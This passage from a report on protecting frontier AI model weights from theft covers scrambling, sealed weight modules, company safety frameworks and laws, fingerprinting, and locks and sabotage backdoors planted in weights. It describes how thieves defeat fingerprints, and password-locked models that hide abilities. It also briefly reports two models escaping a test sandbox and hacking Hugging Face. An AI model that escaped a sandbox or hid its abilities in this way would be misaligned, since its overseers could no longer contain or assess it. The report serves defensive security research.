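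The costs are small, at least on paper. Loading took roughly 1.1 seconds longer per billion weights because of the extra traffic, and Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in ordinary use afterwards. An operator can also reshuffle the pieces while the model is running, in case somebody is watching over a long period. They call the cost negligible if this happens once every 1,000 steps, but each shuffle takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU. If a step takes 30 milliseconds, a figure chosen for illustration, that comes to:

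1.5 seconds ÷ (1,000 × 0.03 seconds) = 5%

The tests covered models of up to 30 billion weights. Jain and colleagues only simulated the attack on the wiring, and the model they reconstructed was a small image classifier. They present CloakLM partly as an answer to the 10 to 20% slowdown that earlier studies of confidential computing found. If the B200 results hold up, a developer with new chips has less reason to choose scrambling over confidential computing, but could still add scrambling to protect the unencrypted weights in GPU memory.

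### A sealed module for the weights

Gekker and colleagues propose a more drastic solution, a sealed device called a secure weight module. It would store the weights and do all the calculations that use them, so the weights would never leave it in readable form. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in similar devices. The module is meant to prevent thieves from copying the weights, whereas a lock trained into the weights would be meant to make a stolen copy useless.

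The chip inside would only run a finished model. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose commands that an attacker could use to copy the weights. It would hold the weights in memory that can be written only once, separate from the memory for questions and answers, with fixed pathways between the two. Another circuit would check for invalid operations, and the device would erase its contents if someone tried to open it. Because such a chip is simpler than an ordinary GPU, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it are secure.

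Nobody has built such a module. The devices that banks use contain fairly simple chips, whereas this module would need something close to a full GPU. Firms that work on sealed enclosures estimate that developing one that could resist a top-priority state operation would take 18 months to four years, and Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years away. They suggest a target of less than 10% performance loss, but that figure isn't based on measurements. A large model would need several modules, and the connections between them would also need protection.

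Some problems would remain even if the engineering succeeded. The proposed chip can't train a model, so the weights would need other protection until training was over. Gekker and colleagues want an early decision on who holds the keys that let a developer load weights and update the device, because the question is as much political as technical. Customers could also still distil the model from its answers. The module could return less information with each answer or add a little noise, but nobody yet knows how to do this so that it reliably prevents copying and keeps the model useful.

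## What companies have promised and laws require

AI companies choose their own defences and don't have to use confidential computing or cap how much data leaves their data centres. Most of the leading ones outline their plans in a safety framework, a public document that sets out which model abilities would call for stronger protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, the American research group that proposed such frameworks in 2023, lists twelve companies that have one. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California and the European Union now attach legal duties to them.

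### Anthropic's two lists

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, committing not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. It dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that the safeguards it had sketched for very capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve, and cited RAND's finding that SL5 was out of reach. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace of development.

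Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, therefore contains two lists. One covers what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the other covers what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the second list alone. Three of its thresholds bear on the theft of weights:

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
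|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current protections, called ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
| Fully automate AI research, or speed it up dramatically | Finish ambitious security research projects, and log and analyse all critical AI development | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |

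SL4 appears only in the right-hand column, so if a model crosses the third threshold, the policy does not require Anthropic to reach SL4 before continuing.

ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, separate from RAND's similarly named SL3. As the company defined it in 2025, it should stop most attackers, including criminal gangs and corporate spies. The definition excluded about ten non-state groups with a state's resources, and state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. In May 2025, the month it put ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders, including employees who could request access to the systems that process the weights.

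Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat it was concerned about involves many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a trick that gets past the safeguards for everyone than from a theft. This is reasonable but incomplete, because an outside hacker who takes over an insider's account gets the insider's access. A company that can't stop its insiders therefore can't reliably stop outsiders either.

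Anthropic published a list of planned ASL-3 controls in October 2024. No one would have permanent access to the weights, and an employee who needed them would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval. The company would also sweep its offices for listening devices and plant fake model weights as bait. Employees would have no legitimate reason to open the fake weights, so anyone who did would probably be an intruder.

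Anthropic sets out its plans beyond ASL-3 in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that it can revise. As of May 2026, the company aimed to complete most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. To free people for that work, it had postponed the first phase of its more experimental security research from May to September 2026. It also doubted that isolated networks, which the SL5 draft depends on, would be feasible within one to two years. Anthropic also says in the roadmap that its models could plausibly automate AI research as soon as early 2027. The model most worth stealing might therefore exist several months before most of the security improvements are due.

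Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model has made a good case that the risk is under control. Neither covers what looks like the most likely situation, in which several companies are about equally advanced and at least one is careless. The company says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

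Outsiders will have trouble checking any of this. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It has to bring in an outside reviewer only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information a safety researcher would need. The company's oversight trust can also ask for a review. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the British research group GovAI welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI nevertheless prefers a company that admits its constraints to one that retains commitments it won't honour.

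### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. The 2025 version left the security standard for Critical models to be written later. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for its hacking ability, which the company confirmed in September. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

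The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and was written to meet legal requirements. It lists encryption of unreleased weights, approval by more than one person, limits on how fast staff can query a model's parameters, background screening and monitoring for unusual activity. These measures are sensible, but OpenAI doesn't say which attackers they are meant to stop, such as gangs or foreign intelligence services. The framework also states that OpenAI runs its models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections by default. Less than two months later, two of its models broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face.

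Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more specific about attackers and ties a recommended security level to each dangerous capability. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, the April version raised the level for models open to misuse, from RAND's SL2 to "Security Level 2+". The plus stands for extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state, such as a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response. The previous version reserved its highest level, SL4, for models that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. The GovAI review does not list that among the changes.

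Google also allows itself to use weaker security than the recommended level if it judges that its protection matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every company used that test, they could all avoid improving their security.

Meta is unusual because it gives away some of its weights. Its 2025 framework promised that for the riskiest models it would stop development and protect the weights as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. In April, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a replacement, which the company calls significantly more rigorous. In August, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, one of its more powerful models, within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026). Meta only has to protect such a model's weights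 from theft until it publishes them, so whether to publish them at all is the more important decision.

In its August 2025 framework, Elon Musk's company xAI aimed for security that would keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models, a target that does not cover theft by states.

### Where outsiders think the companies are

No company publishes the security level it has reached. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have started on SL4, and some were much further behind. This was one person's judgement in May 2025, though Thiergart works with the companies' security staff.

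The security reviews that the Financial Times described in December 2026 also suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic could deter criminals but not state hackers, which is about what SL2 or a partial SL3 would achieve. Anthropic had admitted something similar about itself in August. So Google's SL2+ target, set in 2026, is little higher than the level Thiergart thought most companies had nearly reached a year earlier. The evidence so far suggests that the frameworks mostly describe what companies already do, and leave the harder levels for later or for when all companies adopt them together.

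Companies have a fair reason for saying little about their defences, since details would help a thief. Anthropic gives this as one reason for cutting passages from the public version of its roadmap. But secrecy also hurts a company that has invested heavily in security, because it can't prove this to rivals, who may assume that everyone else is neglecting security. OpenAI cites audits against ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two common business standards, but neither audit includes a test attack by anyone with capabilities like a state's.

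### What the law requires

U.S. states have moved ahead of Congress, with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use cybersecurity to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

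The words "internal or external" mean that a company must cover its own staff in that description. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer that honestly described weak protection and then provided it would meet this duty.

Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation, a small sum compared with the billions a frontier model can cost. No state inspector visits the data centres, so the attorney general would probably depend on leaks, news reports or employees to learn of violations. The law protects some employees who report dangers. Companies must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, but theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury" or leads to some other catastrophic harm. If a foreign agency quietly copied a model and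 used it for espionage, the company might have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it on condition that the legislature bring it close to California's law, but it differs in giving companies 72 hours to report an incident and in creating an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office could build expertise that a general prosecutor may lack, and use it to question companies' frameworks closely.

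The European Union goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models, under Article 55 of the AI Act, to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice explains this requirement. Companies that sign its security chapter agree to state which attackers their defences should stop, "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and to put in place defences that meet that goal. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed this chapter. Meta declined, but the Act still applies to it.

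The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and, since August 2026, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is the only body described here with real power to inspect companies. But it can't easily tell what counts as "adequate", and each company decides for itself whether its "expected" attackers include states.

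The code's security commitment also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Open-weight models catch up quickly, so a model that leads the field in January might need no protection under the code by autumn. The exemption makes sense if the only worry is what a thief could do with the model, since the thief could download a better one.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to comply with these laws and kept their older policies alongside it. As a result, their most ambitious statements about security tend to be outside the document a regulator would enforce. The GovAI review calls this separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomes the fact that Google hasn't done the same.

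### What security costs a company

A developer that wanted SL4 tomorrow would pay for it mainly in speed. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, sets out the problem from the company's side. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, notes that if fewer employees can reach the weights, fewer can contribute to the work, and if teams can't discuss their methods, fewer people notice mistakes. Staff already grumble about using a company phone. He also observes that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. Suppose a company has a three-month lead and its rivals keep their pace:

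time until the lead is gone = lead ÷ slowdown

security that slows work by 50%: 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 months

security that slows work by 10%: 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 months

A company might accept the second figure, but it would expect the first to ruin it. Much therefore depends on the size of the slowdown, which nobody has measured for SL4 or SL5.

The company would also receive only part of the benefit of stronger security. Brundage points out that if a foreign state steals a model and nobody finds out, the harm falls on users and national security, and the company loses no customers. Domestic competitors were never likely to steal the weights, but one that spends less on security gains ground every month. Careful managers could decide that SL3 is enough for their shareholders even if they agree that the country needs more.

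### Can anyone keep a state out?

Brundage uses "security doomer", half in jest, for people who think that capable states will break in whatever a company does, or that stopping them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He takes them seriously. Chinese hackers took millions of security-clearance files from the American government, and Israel and the United States sabotaged a heavily protected Iranian nuclear plant. The sabotage reportedly cost around a billion dollars. A state could justify spending that much to steal a model that would cost it several billion to train, so defences have to improve as models become more expensive.

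He replies that companies should protect fewer things much better. He would give up on keeping most research methods secret and concentrate on the weights, because the file is enormous and almost nobody needs direct access to it. Customers and most researchers only need the model's answers, which can pass through a narrow, closely monitored channel. For the few models that warrant it, he imagines a data centre with armed guards outside, where weights can't leave until several people approve and equipment at both ends of every cable lets through only certain kinds of data.

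Brundage argues that heavy use and strong security can coexist, citing the private keys that underpin secure websites. Billions of people depend on these keys every day, and thefts are rare. But the comparison makes model weights seem easier to protect than they are, because the most valuable keys stay offline most of the time, whereas a popular model's weights are in use all day. His argument is much stronger for an unreleased model that a few thousand employees use, and calculations based on output caps support it in that case.

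Brundage's forecast that shared research could bring the costs down has held up well. He named confidential computing, which by all accounts was not then ready for the largest models. Asad and Grunseid have since measured only small slowdowns from it on newer chips. The technology still can't stop someone with physical access to the server, but the slowdown is now small enough to make it usable, which weakens pessimistic arguments based on cost.

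### Secure weights and the incentive to race

Better protection might also intensify a race between countries. If the loser can steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing hurts less. Call the value of being the only country with a very powerful model V, and let s be the chance that the rival steals it:

advantage of winning = V × (1 − s)

if theft is likely (s = 0.8): 0.2 V

if theft is unlikely (s = 0.2): 0.8 V

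With these invented probabilities, good security makes winning worth four times as much, so governments might spend more and move faster. A state that is falling behind and can't steal the weights might also turn to sabotage. Thiergart expects the incentive to sabotage a rival's systems to rise steeply once AI does most AI research and two countries are nearly level, because even a few weeks' interruption could then be decisive.

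On the other hand, a country can use a lead to be more careful only if it has one. If a rival can steal each new model as soon as it exists, six months of extra safety testing gives the rival six months to use the same model without testing it. By the same logic, Anthropic's firmest promise to delay applies only while the company is clearly ahead. The racing argument also depends on governments and companies knowing how secure their weights are and planning around it. Companies seem to be racing as hard as they can while believing that their security is poor, which suggests that better security would not speed them up much. Weak security looks like the larger danger, but this is a judgement about how leaders would behave, and there is no good precedent to test it against.

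### Help from the government and what it would cost

There is a good case for the public paying part of the cost of keeping weights from a foreign state, since the public gets most of the benefit. Brundage wants governments to fund confidential computing and to support free, well-documented software that lets staff query and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. Thiergart suggests rewarding companies that reach SL4 or SL5 with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. She also suggests that intelligence agencies test the companies' defences by attacking them. These agencies are among the few organisations that know how a first-rate state operation works, and some of their methods, such as placing a spy on the staff, are hard for a commercial tester to imitate legally.

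The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* proposes less dramatic steps. Intelligence agencies would warn companies about foreign operations against them, and security agencies would publish guidance on protecting unreleased models. The president would add AI to the list of critical infrastructure and put one agency in charge of helping the industry. Companies would set up a centre to share warnings. The piece also raises the concern that Chinese hackers could learn more about America's unreleased models than its own leaders know.

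Many of the measures governments usually use to protect secrets would suit AI companies badly. Thiergart thinks that security clearances take too long and that a large share of the technical staff, including some who would be very hard to replace, are not American citizens. If a citizenship rule made a company lose a third of its researchers, its rivals would benefit. Separating teams strictly, as secret programmes normally do, would reduce productivity too much, and few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert.

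Government help also carries risks. The theft of those clearance files shows that an agency holding details of every company's defences would be an attractive target. An agency that tests a company's security also learns how to break in, and might be tempted to keep a weakness secret for its own use. If officials ended up controlling access to the most capable models, the country would have replaced the risk of foreign theft with a concentration of power at home. These risks grow with the degree of government control. Warnings, research funding and test attacks with published rules carry little of that risk, and they address what companies are least able to provide for themselves.

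## Fingerprints that identify a stolen copy

A developer whose weights are stolen despite these defences may later find a suspicious model online and need a fingerprint, a property that identifies its own model, to prove that the suspect is a copy. Some fingerprints arise unintentionally during training. A developer can also plant one by training the model to give odd answers to secret prompts, then try those prompts on the suspect model. Banerjee's secret passphrase is the simplest version of this method. Planting a fingerprint is the mildest of the proposed changes to the weights because the stolen copy keeps working, whereas a lock would disable it.

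### From mislabelled pictures to secret prompts

Adi, Baum and colleagues applied this idea to image classifiers in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), before today's chatbots existed. The owner picks a set of secret pictures, gives each a deliberately wrong label, and trains the model on them along with correctly labelled pictures. Large models can memorise such exceptions without getting noticeably worse at their normal work. If a suspect model gives the secret pictures the same wrong labels, it is very probably a copy.

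Adi and colleagues also wanted to stop people from claiming models that aren't theirs, since anyone can search a finished model for mistakes and pretend to have planted them. In their scheme, the owner publishes a commitment before releasing the model. This is a scrambled version of the secret pictures and labels that nobody can read and the owner can't change later. In a dispute, the owner reveals the originals and anyone can check that they match the commitment.

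Fingerprints for language models use prompts instead of pictures. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether fingerprints survive the kind of fine-tuning ordinary users might do, by planting them in 11 models and fine-tuning those into 51 versions. Early schemes planted at most about 100 fingerprints per model, because teaching a model hundreds of random answers to ordinary sentences made it worse at other tasks.

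Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, with little loss of performance. They did it by choosing answers that were unusual but still made sense. For each prompt, they listed the words the model might produce next, set aside the most likely ones, which together made up 80% of the probability, and picked at random from the next three. For example, the fingerprinted model continues "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role" with "as enzymes in the body".

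An owner needs a large supply of fingerprints because a thief who sees the prompts used in one test can block them afterwards. At ten prompts per test, 24,576 fingerprints would last for about 2,450 tests. *CTCC* (2025) instead ties the odd answer to a rule that spans several turns of a conversation, so the owner can write new prompts under the same rule if some leak.

With thousands of fingerprints, a developer can also give each copy of a model a different set. If Mistral had done this before its 2024 leak, it could have tested the leaked file to find out which early-access copy it came from. Several dishonest recipients could compare their copies and suppress any answers that differ. Nasery and colleagues therefore give each fingerprint to a random subset of copies, so that all the conspirators share some. In their simulations with three conspirators, the owner almost always identified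 at least one once there were more than 2,048 fingerprints in total, or roughly 500 per copy.

### What survives retraining, merging and compression

A thief will probably fine-tune a stolen model, if only to remove its refusals. Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned their marked models on Alpaca, a public set of about 50,000 instructions with answers. More than 4,900 of 8,192 planted fingerprints (over 60%) still worked afterward, as did 77% when only 1,024 were planted. A more forceful way of planting the 1,024 raised their survival rate to 97% but lowered the model's average benchmark score from 61.1 to 58.0.

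They also merged the marked model with a close relative by averaging the two sets of weights:

| Share of the marked model in the mixture | Fingerprints that still worked |
|---|---|
| 90% | 95 to 98% |
| 70% | 86 to 92% |
| 50% | 61 to 74% |
| 20% | 4 to 12% |
| 10% | 1 to 5% |

A thief who mixes the stolen model with a weaker one until the fingerprints are lost also loses much of what made it worth stealing. But the thief loses little if the other model is about as good. An intruder who also finds a late checkpoint from before the owner planted the fingerprints has such a model, with no fingerprints. The owner would have to fingerprint every checkpoint worth stealing, or guard the unmarked ones especially well.

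Other results vary widely. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) sampled only ten marked versions of each of its models with 3 and 7 billion weights, but nearly all of them kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning. *ImF* (2025) tested an older scheme called Chain & Hash on a 7-billion-weight model and found that the scheme's success rate fell from 100% to 50% after fine-tuning, and to 20% after a further attack. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) found that fine-tuning on chatbot conversations cut the success rate of Instructional Fingerprinting to between 0 and 40%. The paper's own method, which plants a statistical pattern in the wording of answers on chosen subjects, stayed at 100%. It also survived quantization, which rounds the weights, and pruning, which deletes the least important ones.

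It is hard to say which scheme is best, because the worst figures for a scheme tend to come from people proposing a replacement. The models tested were also small, mostly with 8 billion weights or fewer. A fingerprint that does well in these tests might not survive a real theft. Nasery and colleagues found that survival declined steadily as they used more fine-tuning data, and a thief who compressed and then repaired the model, as Brown and colleagues imagined, would alter it far more than fine-tuning on 50,000 examples does.

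### How likely a chance match is

An owner who accuses another company needs to know how often an innocent model would pass for a copy. Suppose the owner puts ten secret prompts to a suspect and counts five or more expected answers as a match. Suppose also that an unrelated model gives each expected answer with probability 0.01. There are 252 ways to choose five prompts out of ten, so:

chance of exactly 5 matches = 252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 2.40 × 10⁻⁸

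chance of 6 or more ≈ 0.02 × 10⁻⁸

total ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or about 2.4 in 100 million

The result depends heavily on the 0.01 figure. The unmarked Llama model gave the planted answers an average probability of 0.014. Most of the unrelated models that Nasery and colleagues checked gave most of these answers a probability below 0.1.

| Chance of each expected answer | Chance of at least 5 matches in 10 |
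|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.4 in 100 million |
| 0.014 | 1.3 in 10 million |
| 0.1 | 1.6 in 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 21 in 100 |

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, meaning that an innocent model that happens to match on one prompt is no more likely to match on the next. This could easily be false. Two companies may train on much the same text, and their models may then share the same unusual habits. Suppose that one unrelated model in 1,000 resembles the owner's so closely that it gives each expected answer half the time. Such a model gets at least five matches 62% of the time:

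0.001 × 0.62 ≈ 0.0006, or 6 in 10,000

That is about 26,000 times the original figure, and it comes entirely from one odd model in a thousand.

The owner can avoid relying on assumptions about the suspect by picking each answer at random from three candidates, as in the scheme of Nasery and colleagues. Someone who doesn't know the picks can't do better than one in three on average, however much their model resembles the owner's, and separate random picks make the prompts independent. At that rate, five matches out of ten prove very little, as the last row of the table shows, but the chance of 60 or more matches out of 100 is below one in a million. So the owner should use far more than ten prompts, which is another reason to plant thousands.

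More prompts also make it easier to catch real copies. If each fingerprint has a 60% chance of surviving, independently of the others, a true copy gives at least five matches out of ten only 83% of the time. With 20 prompts and the same threshold of five, that rises to 99.97%. If an unrelated model has a 0.01 chance of matching each prompt, its chance of reaching the threshold also rises, but only to about 1.4 in a million.

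### Fingerprints that nobody planted

In 2024, a team with members from Stanford released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. It turned out to be a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The MiniCPM team set out the evidence in a discussion thread on Hugging Face. Llama3-V ran on MiniCPM's code after some of its parameters were renamed. It could also read characters written on bamboo more than 2,200 years ago, a skill the MiniCPM team had taught its model using its own unpublished scans.

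The team tested both models on 1,000 images of these characters. They gave identical answers on 87% of them, while no other pair of models the team compared agreed on any. MiniCPM made 236 mistakes and Llama3-V 194, and 182 of the images were the same. From these figures one can work out roughly how often the two models made exactly the same mistake:

images that at least one model got wrong = 236 + 194 − 182 = 248

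images that both got right = 1,000 − 248 = 752

identical wrong answers ≈ 870 − 752 = 118

Two good models will often agree because both are right, but 118 identical misreadings of obscure characters are very hard to explain except by copying. Two of Llama3-V's authors apologised and said they would withdraw the model, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024). MiniCPM's weights were already public, so the offence was plagiarism and not a break-in. But the method would work just as well on stolen weights, and any developer that trains on unpublished data may already have such a fingerprint.

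A dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE is much less clear. In July 2025, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Each layer of a language model contains four grids of attention weights, which relate the tokens in a text to one another. Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the numbers in each grid vary, then compared how this changes from the first layer to the last in different models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.927 on average, while most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Models with a known parent, including one expanded from a smaller model, kept patterns very similar to the parent's.

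Huawei denied the claim and said it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own chips (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The accusers' analysis later disappeared from GitHub. They had also pointed to a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's code (Zhang, 2025). Huawei had said it used open-source code under licence, and the notice shows that it reused some of Alibaba's code, but this is not evidence about where the weights came from.

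The 0.927 score needs explaining, but it doesn't prove copying. Yoon and colleagues compared only 12 models, or 66 pairs, which is too few to show that false alarms are rarer than about one in 20. Some pairs within the Qwen family also reached about 0.9, so models from the same family can score almost as high as a suspected copy. Similar training methods might produce similar patterns, and nobody had tested how often they do.

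*Witness Overlap* (2026) reports the kind of test that the Pangu claim lacked. It applied an existing method to 176 language models, comparing their answers without planting anything in them. The method recognised 146 of 160 pairs in which one model derived from the other, and raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs. A match is therefore reason to investigate a model, but not enough to prove that it was copied. At that rate, a developer that screened 100,000 unrelated models would get about 42 false alarms.

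Tests based on natural behaviour also can't reliably distinguish theft from distillation. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) notes that two models can answer alike without sharing any weights, and a distilled model will tend to answer like its source. Planted fingerprints should distinguish the two better, because a company that distils a model is unlikely to have sent it the secret prompts. If the owner can get the suspect model's weights, it can compare them directly with its own. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) traces the ancestry of published models this way, without planted fingerprints. When an American official accuses a Chinese company of covertly copying a model, as happened with Kimi K3 in July 2026, tests like these could help establish whether the company took the weights or only trained on the model's answers.

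### How a thief can answer

A thief who runs the model as a public service controls every question it receives and every answer it returns. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten recent schemes as such a thief could, using models with about 1 billion and 8 billion weights. By screening prompts or altering answers, they made eight of the schemes fail on every fingerprint and the other two fail on 94% and 65%. The models remained nearly as useful to ordinary customers. One of the eight was the scheme that had planted 24,576 fingerprints in Llama, and several of the researchers who developed it also worked on these attacks.

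These results are a better guide to theft than the fine-tuning tests, most of which assume a user who isn't trying to hide anything. *Stemma* (2026), which compares models' answers without planting anything, likewise assumes that the service's operator doesn't know which prompts the owner will use. A thief who evades only some of the fingerprints may still be caught. If 35% of them still work, 100 prompts will produce about 35 matches, while an unrelated model with a 1% chance of matching on each prompt would produce one on average. Owners can also design new schemes to resist a hostile operator, but a thief only has to defeat the scheme that was in the model when it was stolen.

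The thief might also plant a rival fingerprint in the stolen copy and claim to be the owner. Both parties could then show that the copy gives their secret answers. A dated commitment helps the real owner prove that it chose its prompts before the thief had the model. The owner can also show that its original lacks the thief's fingerprint, while the thief can't produce a version that lacks the owner's. Chain & Hash calculates the answers from the prompts and a secret key, which makes it practically impossible to pick convenient answers afterward. Forgery matters to a company that expects to end up in court, but it is of little use to an intelligence service, which would rather deny having the model than claim to own it.

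### A state that never shows the model to anyone

The simplest way for a thief to defeat a fingerprint test that relies on queries is to keep outsiders from querying the model. Nasery, Contente and colleagues assume that the thief offers the model to the public, and Banerjee assumes the same when he suggests his passphrase. A state that runs a stolen model on an isolated network for hacking or weapons research never has to let the owner query it. The owner can't compare weights either without the state's copy of the file.

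The owner might still find traces of the model in text the thief sends out, such as propaganda posts or deceptive emails. The owner could in principle detect a statistical pattern planted in the model's wording there without querying the model. Semantically conditioned watermarks survived paraphrasing in their designers' tests, but the owner chose the subject and knew which model had written the answer. A few intercepted emails on a subject the owner didn't choose would be much weaker evidence. Code and hacking commands would probably be weaker still, since they leave less freedom in the choice of words.

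A spy or defector with access to the model could type in the secret prompts, and a matching fingerprint would turn a rumour of theft into strong evidence. Governments might value that evidence for deterrence. But the hard part for an intelligence service is getting a source with that access, and the same source could probably report the theft without a fingerprint.

Fingerprints are therefore most useful against people who let strangers use the model, such as a leaker, a company that passes off a copy as its own work, or a criminal who sells access. Planting them takes little effort, so a developer may as well do it for those cases. They do almost nothing against a state that uses the model in secret, unless an insider helps.

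## Locks and traps inside a stolen model

A fingerprint is useful only if the owner can query the stolen copy, but other changes to the weights work even if the owner never finds it. A lock makes the model perform badly for anyone without a key. Decoys are false answers that appear once someone removes the model's safeguards. A sabotage backdoor spoils the thief's work when a particular date, place or phrase comes up. Anthropic has also tried a published instruction that its models should stop helping if someone steals them. All of these methods have to withstand a thief who can retrain the weights.

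### Locks that need a key

The idea of locking a model is several years old. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) lists early methods that train a model to need a secret key, which the owner can keep in trusted hardware. It also describes MimosaNet, which stops a thief from fine-tuning a model by adding weights that have no effect until someone alters them, and then badly disrupt the model. Shevlane still thought it was hard to control a model on someone else's computer, and that developers should keep their models on their own servers.

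In *Authority Backdoor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a lock for image classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories. The key is a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, meant to be derived from tiny manufacturing differences in one particular chip. They trained the classifier on pictures with the patch and correct labels, and on pictures without the patch and random wrong labels, so it worked properly only on pictures with the patch.

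They then simulated a thief who knew that a lock existed but not what the patch looked like, and searched for any patch that would bring the correct labels back. To resist this attack, they trained a hardened version on pictures with random noise added. The table shows the accuracy of one small classifier, ResNet-18, on three collections of pictures.

| | CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | GTSRB (43 traffic signs) | Tiny ImageNet (200 categories) |
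|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 94.23% | 99.06% | 56.27% |
| Lock, with the key | 94.13% | 98.55% | 53.03% |
| Lock, without the key | 6.02% | 9.40% | 5.76% |
| Lock, with the attacker's patch | 94.26% | 97.62% | 14.10% |
| Hardened lock, with the key | 78.48% | 62.75% | 18.52% |
| Hardened lock, with the attacker's patch | 14.18% | 14.24% | 12.86% |

The 6.02% accuracy is below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten categories, so the model must still partly recognise the pictures and avoid their correct labels. The attack restored this ability to recognise pictures almost completely on two of the three collections. Hardening stopped the attack, but on Tiny ImageNet it left the rightful owner with a third of the original accuracy.

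The hardened lock's mathematical guarantee covers only small changes to a picture. The owner's patch still unlocks the model, so a different search might find a patch that works. Yang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning didn't break the lock, but they used only 100 pictures for this test, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures.

Language models can have locks too. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that a few correct demonstrations are enough to unlock such a model, so the lock would hardly delay a thief. But Greenblatt and colleagues built it to find out whether testers could uncover hidden abilities, not to stop thieves, and a lock designed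 to prevent theft might hold out longer.

### Why a lock on a small classifier proves little

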